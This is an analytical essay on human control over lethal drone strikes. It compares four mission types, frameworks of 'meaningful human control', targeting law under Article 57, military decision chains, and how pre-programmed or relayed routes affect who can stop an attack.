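# Human control of lethal decisions by unmanned aircraft, and what pre-programmed routes change

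## Unmanned aircraft, targets and the meaning of human control

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, is an aircraft with no crew on board. A pilot may fly it from a ground station over a data link, it may follow a route that planners stored in it before take-off, or it may steer itself using its own sensors. Armed forces use drones for surveillance and to carry missiles and bombs. Some models are themselves weapons that fly to a target and explode. Governments that use armed drones usually say that a person decides whom to kill. Checking this claim requires knowing who chose the target, when, and on what information, and very little of that can be inferred from how the aircraft flew.

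Much of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous", which people use for anything that moves without a driver. In the debate about weapons, it describes a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though official definitions vary. A drone can therefore cross a country with nobody at the controls and still not be an autonomous weapon, if a person picked its target. The Indian news magazine Outlook India (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that artificial intelligence used only for navigation does not necessarily make a weapon autonomous.

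### Flying, finding and releasing force

A strike by an unmanned aircraft involves three functions: flying to the right place, finding and identifying the target, and releasing force, which may mean firing a missile, dropping a bomb or detonating the aircraft itself. Engineers can automate any one of these and leave the others to people.

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argue that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A self-driving car steers itself, but its passenger still chooses the destination and perhaps the route. They also compare a toaster with a landmine. Both use a simple mechanical switch and run without a person once set, but their risks are very different. The comparison also shows that a machine's autonomy in a task is separate from its sophistication. A mine is a crude device, yet no person chooses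 the victim who steps on it. A drone with advanced software for navigating through radio jamming may be unable to choose what it hits.

Scharre and Horowitz divide finding a target into several tasks, including acquiring, tracking, identifying, prioritising and selecting it. The important distinction is between identifying and selecting. Software may recognise a tank and draw a box around it on an operator's screen, but the tank is selected as a target only when someone decides to attack that particular tank.

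A drone that explodes on reaching a stored position carries out a decision people made before launch. They chose both the place and the act, so the drone has no alternatives to choose between. Its automatic release is easy to misread as the drone's own decision because no person triggers the explosion at that moment.

### Four reference missions

Four invented missions will serve as fixed points.

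**Remotely piloted strike.** A crew in a ground station watches a warehouse through a drone's camera for two hours. They see men unloading what they take to be rockets, consult their commander, wait for a bus to pass, and fire a missile.

In a fixed-coordinate strike, planners might study satellite pictures of a radar station on a hill, and an officer approves it as a target. The drone takes off at night, follows its stored route for three hours with no data link, and detonates at the coordinates. If the radar was moved that afternoon and shepherds are now sheltering in the building, the drone still strikes it.

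In **operator-designated homing**, for example, an operator marks an armoured vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows it by its camera image. Jamming then cuts the link, but the drone carries on and hits the vehicle. According to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry has described interceptor drones that work in roughly this way. The operator picks the incoming aircraft and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor carries out the rest of the attack itself.

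**On-board target selection.** A commander may send a drone to search a valley for mobile rocket launchers without knowing which one it will find, or whether any are there. Software compares the camera images with a stored profile, and the drone dives at the first match, which may be a launcher or a lorry carrying pipes. Investigators have reported that the target was chosen on board in a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

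| Mission | Flying | Selecting the target | Releasing force | Power to stop the attack after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted strike | Crew, over a data link | Crew, in flight | Crew | Until the crew fires, while the link holds |
| Fixed-coordinate strike | Stored route | People, before launch | Automatic, on arrival | None |
| Operator-designated homing | Operator, then the aircraft | Operator, in flight | Automatic, on reaching the object | Only while the link holds |
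| On-board target selection | The aircraft | Software, within an area and a target type that people set | Automatic, after a match | Only if there is a link and someone is watching |

A fixed-coordinate strike and a mission in which the drone selects its own target could look identical to a witness on the ground. In both, a drone arrives with no pilot and no radio traffic, and explodes. The missions differ in how the target was chosen, which the witness cannot see. A stored route does not identify the type of mission either. A remotely piloted drone may follow stored points to its patrol area before its crew starts searching, and a drone that selects its own target may reach its search area the same way.

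### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists usually describe human involvement in terms of a loop. Scharre and Horowitz give the common definitions. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a function, then stops and waits for a person before continuing. With a human "on the loop", the machine performs the function by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", the machine performs the function by itself and nobody can intervene.

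These labels are too coarse for the four missions. The fixed-coordinate strike is out of the loop by the definition just given, since nobody can intervene after launch. That puts it in the same class as a drone that hunts for launchers on its own. But according to a text from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, "in the loop" could mean as little as pressing a button, or even programming a weapon for a mission. By that definition, the same strike is in the loop.

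It is also unclear which loop people mean. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the American directive on the subject, proposes dropping the "loop" labels altogether. He argues that they suggest continuous oversight of each weapon, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have, and that they lead people to confuse the operator's control of a weapon with the commander's authority over a mission. He prefers to speak of human judgment before the use of force. The Dutch government instead keeps the term and locates control in a "wider loop" that includes the planning stage. That may suit a fixed target that planners know exists, but it is much less convincing for a drone searching among civilians, because the planners cannot know what it will come across.

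### Five levels of sharing

A finer scale comes from Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. He took it from research on how people supervise machinery and set it out in *Staying in the loop* (2016). Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, adapt it slightly. In their version, human control decreases from L1 to L5:

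- **L1:** a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** software offers a choice of targets and a person picks among them.
- **L3:** software selects the target, but the attack needs a person's approval.
- **L4:** software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can override it or abort.
- **L5:** software selects and attacks by following goals that people set at planning or activation, and nobody is involved after that.

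Amoroso and Tamburrini want L1 or L2 as the rule. They would permit L3 for some attacks, chiefly on targets that people have planned in advance, and L4 only for purely defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down incoming rockets. They reject L5. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, is stricter and rejects L3, L4 and L5. His reason is automation bias: people who merely approve a machine's proposal tend to accept it even when other evidence should make them doubt it.

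A remotely piloted strike is L1. It becomes L2 or L3 if software begins proposing the targets, even though the aircraft, crew and trigger stay the same. On-board target selection is L5, or L4 if someone is watching with a working veto, and losing the link can turn L4 into L5 mid-flight. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign L1 to operator-designated homing, in which a munition locks on to a target chosen by a person, and to a salvo fired at one specific line of tanks. A missile sent to search a marked area for anything that fits its target description is a borderline case for them, but they would not exempt it from the general rule.

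The fixed-coordinate strike fits Sharkey's levels badly. L1, his top level, describes it well enough if read literally, since a person selected the target and software had no part in the choice. But Sharkey also requires that the commander be aware of the situation in the target area, be able to notice and react to changes since the planning, and have a means of stopping the attack quickly. Nobody can meet the last two conditions once the drone is in the air without a link. Awareness is more debatable, because Sharkey words it in two ways, as awareness at the time of the attack and as awareness at the time of initiating it. If launching the drone initiates the attack, well-informed planners could satisfy the second wording.

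Neither L3 nor L5 fully fits this case. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow L3 for planned targets, reasoning that people have already made the decision and an operator need only confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Without a link, the operator can confirm this no later than launch, so nobody checks during the three hours of flight that follow. L5 matches the lack of human involvement during those three hours, but it is defined by software selecting the target, which does not happen here.

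The scale ranks missions by who picks the target, but does not account for whether a person can call off the attack. A person can do both in the remotely piloted strike, while in the fixed-coordinate strike people choose the target but cannot stop the attack. Operator-designated homing has the same problem after the link is lost, though usually for a much shorter time.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

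The term "meaningful human control", which now dominates the debate, began as a complaint that "human control" was too vague. In March 2013 a British minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Two years earlier his ministry had written in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this could be lawful if the system properly assessed the legal rules. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, set the two statements side by side. The group argued that a person would set some parameters of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon, so requiring "human control" without defining it would not rule out any weapon. It called instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks. People would need adequate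 information about the target and its surroundings, a person would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible would have to answer for the outcome.

Article 36 (2016) says it coined the phrase "meaningful human control", although Amoroso and Tamburrini trace an earlier use to an article on robotic warfare from 2001–2002. The group certainly brought it into wider use. In May 2014, delegations from 87 countries met in Geneva for the first talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. The phrase emerged there as a major theme, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly backed human control over individual attacks. As the phrase spread, people dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research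 institute, warned that without them the phrase could refer to control over weapon systems in general, or over their critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. The talks continue, and a review conference is due to open in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

The fullest early account of what the phrase requires is a briefing for the Geneva delegates by Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), start from two premises: that most people find a machine using force with no human control unacceptable, and that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any real sense. From there they arrive at four elements:

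- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the place of use;
- timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They attach these to the "attack", the unit of action that the laws of war regulate. An attack may involve several blows against several objects. But a general who approves a campaign does not, by doing so, control each attack within it. A machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgment.

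Not everyone accepts that control must include a power to intervene. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, name three components: informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators. None of these requires a way to stop the weapon after launch. Horowitz reports that the American government has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a degree of supervision that many guided weapons, let alone unguided ones, do not meet. The objection is serious, since nobody can recall an artillery shell. Roff and Moyes leave some room for it. They write that what counts as "timely" may range from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm at stake. They are firmer that a person must activate the weapon while the information behind the decision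 is still relevant.

### When an early decision still counts

A pre-programmed route leaves the choice of target with people but makes them choose earlier. A shell lands soon after the decision to fire, while a fixed-coordinate strike can land hours after the decision, by which time the information behind it may be out of date. Article 36 argued in 2016 that, in places of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation both reduce human control, because people come and go and the commander's purpose may change. A fixed coordinate reduces the area almost to a point but does not shorten the period.

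In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, doubted whether a weapon that releases force some time after activation leaves enough opportunity to depart from a pre-programmed plan when something unexpected happens. He thought the laws of war seem to assume that somebody on the spot can still change course. Yet he accepted that a commander who sends a weapon only where there are no civilians has exercised human control from a distance by choosing the terrain.

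So an early decision can count as human control, but only under certain conditions. Suppose an officer approves two fixed-coordinate strikes on the same morning, with the same type of drone. One drone goes to a radar on a bare hill, twenty minutes away. The other goes to a house where an enemy commander slept last night, in a town five hours away. The officer chose both targets and can recall neither drone. The radar will very probably still be on its hill when the drone arrives, but nobody can say who will be in the house.

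## Decisions people make before a weapon is released

In a remotely piloted strike, the crew can watch the target and choose when to fire, so human control is easier to find than in the other three missions. But several people share the decision. Senior officials set limits long before the flight, analysts estimate the likely damage, a commander approves the target, and a pilot releases the weapon. To judge whether people controlled the strike on the warehouse, an investigator needs to know who took each step and what that person knew at the time.

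An older edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes these steps. The Air Force released a new edition on 1 May 2026, with 50 changed definitions and added requirements on civilian harm, according to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). The older edition distinguishes deliberate targeting, for targets that planners find early enough to schedule, from dynamic targeting, for targets found too late to schedule. The distinction depends on time, so deliberate targeting can include mobile targets. The warehouse is a dynamic target because the crew sees the rockets only in flight.

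| Decision | Who makes it | Who informs or advises | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules of engagement | Political leaders and senior commanders | Legal advisers, planners, operators | The rules and lists in force that day |
| Approving the target | The commander with authority over that kind of target | Analysts, targeting staff, legal adviser | A target folder with a named approver |
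| Identifying it positively | The commander or crew with authority to engage | Sensor operator, analysts | Video and recordings of the crew's conversation |
| Judging the expected civilian harm | The commander | Analysts who make the estimate, legal adviser | The estimate, its time, and the commander's reasons |
| Authorising release | The commander, or the pilot if the commander has passed the authority down | Crew, legal adviser | An order with a name and a time |
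| Releasing the weapon | The pilot | Sensor operator, who keeps the aim | The aircraft's weapon log |
| Calling the attack off | The commander or the pilot | Anyone who notices a change | Calls to stop, and the response to them |

### From the rules of engagement to the trigger

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when and how forces may fight. American forces have standing rules that apply everywhere, and the president, the defence secretary and commanders add others for each operation. These rules may be stricter than the law of war but never looser. They also set out who may approve a strike. Striking a power grid that serves both an airbase and a town, for example, may need approval from a higher level than striking a purely military target.

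The Air Force warns its staff that some restrictions appear under names other than "rules of engagement". Commanders keep a no-strike list, which includes known hospitals and religious buildings, and a restricted list of targets that need special permission. Other restrictions are in the daily instructions to aircrews. An investigator who asks only for the rules of engagement could miss a relevant restriction. Allies in the same operation may also follow different rules. In *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, the United States reserves the right to use its own, narrower definition of a target. It also does not accept the doctrine's wording on distinction, the principle that attackers must tell civilians from combatants.

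Approving a target, such as a warehouse, means deciding that it is a lawful object of attack, that hitting it serves the commander's aims, and that its location is correct. For planned targets, specialist staff assemble the case. Under the U.S. Air Force instruction *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (8 June 2026), they measure coordinates, match weapons to targets and estimate damage. If they change a weapon choice made by a higher headquarters, they must send the change to the person with authority over the engagement, who validates it before the mission. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page manual in which the military leadership warned that careless target development could do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

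For a dynamic target, the same checks have to be done in minutes. The Air Force advises commanders to delegate the authority to engage to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the crew, though authority over some sensitive targets stays above the commander of the whole operation. European forces face pressure to delegate more. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends this to speed up operations, alongside strong legal safeguards. Delegation keeps the decision with a person, but that person may lack the staff, time or wider picture that a headquarters would have had.

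Positive identification is the judgment that the thing on the screen is what the attackers think it is. The sensor operator, who controls the camera, has great influence over this judgment without formal authority. If the operator describes long objects outside a warehouse as rockets, everyone else starts from that description. The Air Force notes that an armed drone can often find and identify a target almost at once, and that the crew may then engage it without a lengthy approval process. This saves time but leaves the identification to a few people looking at one picture. Misidentification can happen even after hours of watching, as in the 2021 Kabul strike, when American forces mistook an aid worker for a bomber.

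Assessing civilian harm involves two separate tasks. Analysts first estimate the damage, using a five-step method and software that American forces must use for explosive weapons. The commander then judges whether the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Software can help with the estimate but cannot settle the judgment, because there is no common unit for civilian lives and destroyed rockets. American doctrine once contained a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher approval, though a strike below it could still be unlawful. The Pentagon dropped the value in 2018, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Removed Non-Combatant Casualty Cut-Off Value From Doctrine in 2018*.

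An estimate of harm also goes out of date quickly. The analyst who estimated the risk to the street outside the warehouse did not know that a bus would come, but the crew did. By waiting for it to pass, they made part of the harm judgment themselves.

American leaders have repeatedly told their forces to take these decisions seriously. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, signed an action plan on civilian harm in 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* On 26 May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, wrote to them that protecting civilians is part of how they plan and target, as Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports. Only the records of particular strikes can show whether crews and staff did what their commanders expected.

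Authorising release is a further decision, because a commander may approve a target and still hold back the order to fire. In scheduled missions the American air commander normally gives the crews authority to engage, so a pilot may both authorise and carry out the attack. In dynamic missions the crew may need clearance from someone outside the aircraft or ground station. The Air Force requires that the operator receive and understand the order.

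The pilot then releases the weapon. If it is a laser-guided missile, the sensor operator holds the laser on the target until impact. Before the release, the commander can withdraw permission and the pilot can decline to fire. Afterwards, the sensor operator can sometimes steer the missile to empty ground, but only for a few seconds.

Legal advisers take part in almost every stage but don't make the decisions. The Air Force tells its lawyers to review targets against the law and the rules of engagement, and leaves the final decision to commanders and operators. Australian practice follows the same division. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, imagines a commander with ninety seconds to accept or refuse a target recommended by software. The legal officer has thirty seconds to advise, and the commander authorises the strike. In that time, a lawyer can do little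 more than check what others have prepared. The absence of a legal objection is therefore weak evidence for an investigator that the commander made a judgment.

### What the law requires, and of whom

The main treaty rule on these decisions is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions on wars between states. It places duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack:

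- They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it.
- They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

Many states understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military and humanitarian considerations. The article also requires attackers to give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

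A separate clause requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. The drafters did not say who must act, so the duty can apply to a pilot or sensor operator who had no part in the planning. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. Under that reading, the duty binds the warehouse crew as long as they can still hold fire, but in a fixed-coordinate strike it binds nobody once the drone is out of contact, which leaves only the planners' own duties.

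Article 57 places duties on those who plan or decide on an attack, without mentioning rank. A sergeant who decides on an attack therefore has the same duties as a general who does, although less may be feasible for the sergeant, who has fewer sources of information. When Switzerland ratified the treaty in 1982, it declared that these duties fell only on commanders at battalion or group level and above, but it withdrew the declaration in 2005.

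The treaty binds only the states that joined it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not. The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so the Air Force is slightly wrong to describe the country as "not a signatory". States outside the treaty are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they consider them obligatory. The International Committee of the Red Cross included the main precautions among these rules in its 2005 study of customary law. The United States has never accepted Article 57 word for word, but the Pentagon tells American forces in its *Law of War Manual* to take feasible precautions when planning and carrying out attacks.

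The remaining differences can affect a particular strike. The Air Force accepts the protocol's definition of a military objective as customary law. Under that definition, an object must contribute effectively to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage at the time. Yet the American government automatically treats two categories as military objectives: military equipment and bases, and objects that contain military objectives. So if the warehouse contains rockets, American planners need not ask whether an attack would bring a definite advantage, a question that officers from a state party would have to answer. The American planners must still weigh the civilian harm.

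### Commissioned officers and custom

Armed forces reserve some of the seven decisions for commissioned officers through their own regulations and habits, but the law of war does not require this for any of them. Commanders with the authority to approve targets are in practice commissioned officers, and so are American military lawyers, who only advise. Rules about who may sit at the controls vary much more.

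In December 2015, the US Air Force announced that it would let enlisted airmen, who rank below officers, fly the Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Enlisted Drone Pilots Coming* reported that they would not be allowed to fly its two armed drones, the Predator and the Reaper. Airman Magazine's *Flying Sergeants* describes the twelve airmen in the first group as the first enlisted airmen to fly aircraft since 1942. Enlisted airmen already worked on the Reaper as sensor operators, so they could hold the laser on a target but could not be the pilot who fired at it.

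Air & Space Forces Magazine has reported the Air Force's earlier reasons for using only officers with full pilot training on the Predator and Reaper. The aircraft flew in controlled airspace, where the rules called for pilots qualified to fly on instruments, and the service thought these officers were better prepared to use weapons under time pressure. The Air Force did not claim that the law required officers. The first reason is unrelated to weapons, and the second concerns training that sergeants could also receive. The magazine's *The Enlisted RPA Pilot Beta Test* reports that General Carlisle, then a senior commander, said he had no doubt enlisted airmen could do the Global Hawk mission and hinted that their role might grow.

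By 2022 the experiment was shrinking because the Air Force was retiring the Global Hawk. Air Force Times' *Plan to give enlisted pilots new jobs back on track after complaints* (2022) reported that the enlisted pilots could seek a commission, which required a college degree, or take enlisted jobs outside the cockpit. Neither choice let them move to the Reaper as enlisted pilots, which suggests that the 2015 rule still held. Readers would need to check the Air Force's current personnel rules to confirm whether it holds in 2026 and how many enlisted pilots remain.

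Other services let enlisted soldiers operate armed aircraft. The US Army has long used them to operate its Gray Eagle drone, which can fire the same type of missile as the Reaper. In Britain, the Army Air Corps trains sergeants to fly the Apache, a crewed attack helicopter. The ban on enlisted Reaper pilots is therefore one service's choice. Rank also doesn't show whether a decision was well informed. A sergeant who has watched the warehouse for two hours may know more about it than the colonel who approves the strike, and investigators who look only for an officer's signature would miss that.

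### A pilot who decides little

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, argues that even a pilot sitting in the aircraft often has no real part in the decision. She gives an example in *Autonomous weapons*, a post she wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog after interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a night of heavy rain and thick cloud.

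Before take-off, the pilot receives a package describing the target, a compound, with its coordinates, the aim point, the estimated civilian harm, the recommended weapons and the weather forecast. Commanders, lawyers and intelligence staff have already approved the target. In the air, the pilot finds the compound by navigating to the stored coordinates. The pilot would normally confirm its identity with the aircraft's sensors, but here the weather prevents that, so the pilot relies on the earlier approval and the aircraft's systems. Tracking is trivial because the compound does not move. Because the risk of civilian harm is low, the pilot may not need to ask for final permission. The aircraft's computer suggests the best moment, the pilot presses the release switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. Afterwards, the pilot may be able to report little more than that the bomb hit.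 The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or examine the legal questions at any stage.

According to Ekelhof, a pilot who releases a weapon could be seen as merely obeying a computer or as making an informed decision about a known target and a known weapon. She considers the choice between these readings too narrow a question. She describes control as distributed among the people who set objectives, those who develop and approve targets, and those who estimate harm, judge whether it is excessive and choose weapons. She warns that a treaty that ignores this distribution could weaken existing law.

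Her case is a strong objection to any rule that examines only the person at the trigger. Such a rule would condemn a good deal of ordinary bombing from crewed aircraft and overlook the people who made the important choices. Her case is a much weaker objection to requiring human control over each attack. In the F-16 mission, many people shared the work of considering the particular compound, its coordinates, the weapon for it and the probable harm around it, but all of that work concerned a single attack. The same can be true when a drone strikes fixed coordinates, but not when on-board software selects the target, because nobody has examined the particular lorry it picks, however many people share control.

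A weakness of distributed control is that each person can do a careful job while nobody assesses the attack as a whole. The pilot trusts the planners, and the planners trust the analysts. Ekelhof notes that staff may approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use, although the weapon largely determines the harm. Article 57 suggests a remedy, since somebody has to decide on the attack itself, considering the target, the weapon and the expected harm together. If an inquiry cannot find that person, "distributed control" may describe an organisation where nobody made that decision, even though everyone contributed to the attack.

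The F-16 also differs from a drone without a data link. Ekelhof's pilot may decide little about the target, but headquarters can change its decision and call the pilot by radio until the bomb leaves the aircraft. The bomb then falls for perhaps a minute. The drone sent against the radar station in the fixed-coordinate strike flies for three hours with no such contact.

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, puts much more weight on the person at the point of decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a long firefight in August 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, and he authorised fire. His men fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He concedes that software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants people to make the lethal decision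 in close ground combat. He is more willing to accept autonomous weapons in emptier places, such as the open ocean or high altitude. His account is one man's recollection of a human error, so it cannot show that people choose targets better than machines. It does show that responsibility can be clear when one person decides. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, and in a long planning chain it may be hard to find anyone who can say the same.

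*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Australia, argues that "control" assumes too much supervision of each machine. It proposes "command" instead, in which a leader states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk and lets subordinates work out the rest. This leaves more to subordinates than distributed control does. In Ekelhof's example of distributed control, people divide up decisions about one known target, whereas a commander who gives only a purpose and limits may leave the choice of target to the subordinate. Armies let human subordinates make that choice because people can understand an order and answer for what they do. The paper rates machines "Yes and No" on several of the principles that this style of command requires.

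### The American doctrine of April 2026

If much of the control lies in planning, then software used in planning deserves as much attention as software on the aircraft. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which covers all the American services, but did not announce it. Bloomberg News obtained the document and described it in a report that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

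The same document warns commanders not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it makes them responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply any. It also expands the material on reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon had recently announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg could not establish whether the revision reflects lessons from the war with Iran, and the Joint Staff described it as the result of a process lasting several years.

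Asked for comment, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing present systems and the chapter describes possible future ones. But the official did not specify which decisions count as critical. The statement would still be true if software proposed the warehouse as a target, identified the rockets and estimated the harm, and a commander then approved the strike in twenty seconds. In that case, people would have done little of the work that Ekelhof describes, and automation bias could weaken the judgment they did exercise.

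The doctrine's phrase about AI that "initiates actions" is just as vague. It could cover anything from turning a camera towards a suspicious vehicle to firing at it. If it includes firing, American forces would move from having a person approve each attack to having a person watch and step in when needed. Outsiders cannot settle this from the text because the Pentagon has not released the document, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

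AI can also add to human judgment during planning. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might catch a school next to a naval base while leaving the decision with the commander. A measure in a House bill would require the Pentagon to issue guidelines for AI that supports target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to engage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The measure would extend Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said this would be a "big change".

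## Flying a pre-programmed route

The drone in a fixed-coordinate strike follows a stored route that nobody can change after launch. Many other unmanned aircraft also follow stored routes, but their operators can redirect them. To judge whether people controlled a strike, an investigator has to establish what planners stored in the aircraft and whether anyone could change it after launch.

### What planners store

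A pre-programmed route is a series of points, each with a position and a height. Planners may also set speeds, or arrival times for certain points. The route ends at a runway if the aircraft is meant to return, and at the target if the aircraft is itself the weapon. Planners also store instructions for failures, such as a jammed satellite signal, a failing engine or a broken data link. They choose before take-off whether a drone in trouble should, for example, turn back across a town or come down in the sea.

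The aircraft carries out its stored plan, including any mistakes in it. In December 1999, a Global Hawk surveillance drone landed safely at an air base in California, then sped up when it should have been taxiing slowly. It was following its stored plan, which called for 155 knots (nearly 290 km/h) on that stretch. The drone ran off the runway and its nose gear collapsed. The US Air Force traced the unintended speed to the planning software.

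An aircraft can only follow a route if it can work out where it is, and designers usually combine two or three ways of doing so:

- **Satellite navigation** uses timed signals from systems such as the American GPS. It is accurate to a few metres, but the signals are weak. An opponent can drown them out, which is jamming, or send false ones that shift the aircraft's calculated position, which is spoofing.
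- **Inertial navigation** uses sensors that measure every acceleration and turn, from which a computer calculates how far the aircraft has moved. Jamming has no effect on it. Small errors add up, though, so the calculated position gets worse the longer the aircraft flies without an outside correction.
- **Terrain matching** compares the ground below with a stored map, using either measured heights or camera pictures. It needs recognisable ground and a reasonably current map, and it has little to work with over open sea.

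All three methods locate the aircraft but do not show who is at the destination. This is true even when terrain matching uses a camera and image-recognition software, because the software is matching the camera's pictures to a place already on file. A camera in the wreckage is therefore weak evidence that the drone chose its own target. Investigators would have to find out what the software compared the pictures with.

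### Routes that operators can change, and routes they cannot

The Global Hawk flies most of a mission along a route of stored waypoints. Its pilot uses a keyboard and mouse instead of a control stick, and can send it new waypoints over a satellite link, move it to another area or order it home. The pilot avoids hours of steering but can still intervene. An armed drone that flies to its patrol area this way remains under supervised control throughout.

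A one-way attack drone with no link is very different. Since 2022, Russia has launched thousands of Shahed-136 drones at Ukraine. The Shahed-136 is an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself under the name Geran. According to 24 Канал's *Из Беларуси в Киев* ("From Belarus to Kyiv", 2026), a Ukrainian news report, the first ones used inertial and satellite navigation to fly to target coordinates that crews had loaded before launch. Their attacks closely matched the fixed-coordinate strike, and many people still picture the Shahed this way.

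Operators can now steer a growing share of Shahed drones in flight. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said in June that Russia had been fitting radio modems to Shaheds for several years. His remarks appear in LB.ua's *Відключення ретрансляторів у Білорусі скасує для РФ можливість онлайн-керування дронами* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the relay stations that carry the modems' signal. Through these modems, operators inside Russia receive the drone's camera pictures and steer it. Some Russian drones used Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, until SpaceX blocked the unauthorised terminals in early February 2026.

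Russia has since relied more on mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's signals to extend the link beyond the range of a single radio. The Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'* (2026) describes a strike on the Inkom business centre in Kyiv, footage of which Russian forces released on 29 September. According to Beskrestnov, one jet-powered drone hit the building while a second circled almost three kilometres up, relaying the signal and filming the attack. Beskrestnov works for one side in the war, but the Russian footage supports his main point, since a drone cannot send live pictures without a link.

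Герц (2026), in *Дрони стають мережею* ("Drones Become a Network"), puts the range of live control at about 150 km from the nearest ground station, and up to 175 km in some conditions. Beskrestnov put it at up to 200 km for each relay point, and said that towers in Russia and occupied Ukraine could not reach Lviv in the far west. Operators can therefore redirect a drone over a border region, while another of the same model, launched the same night toward Lviv, may have been beyond their control for hours. An investigator cannot tell from the model alone which kind of mission a drone flew.

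Ukraine has been more guarded about its own long-range drones. Its military intelligence service has published video from drones diving on radars and parked aircraft in Crimea. The camera is destroyed with the drone, so the drone must have transmitted the video in flight. This shows that it could send data to its operators, but not that they could steer it. The video is also weak evidence about the Ukrainian drones that strike refineries a thousand kilometres or more inside Russia, where maintaining a link is much harder. As of late 2026, it is safest to assume that some of each country's drones carry links and some do not, and that whether a drone had one must be established for each strike.

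Whether the target was moving can help show how the drone was guided. Beskrestnov said that without the link, Russian forces would be unable to attack locomotives in real time. A drone flying to stored coordinates would miss a train that has moved on, so a hit on a moving train means that someone steered the drone or that it homed on the train with its own sensors. A hit on a building is much less informative, because all four reference missions could end that way.

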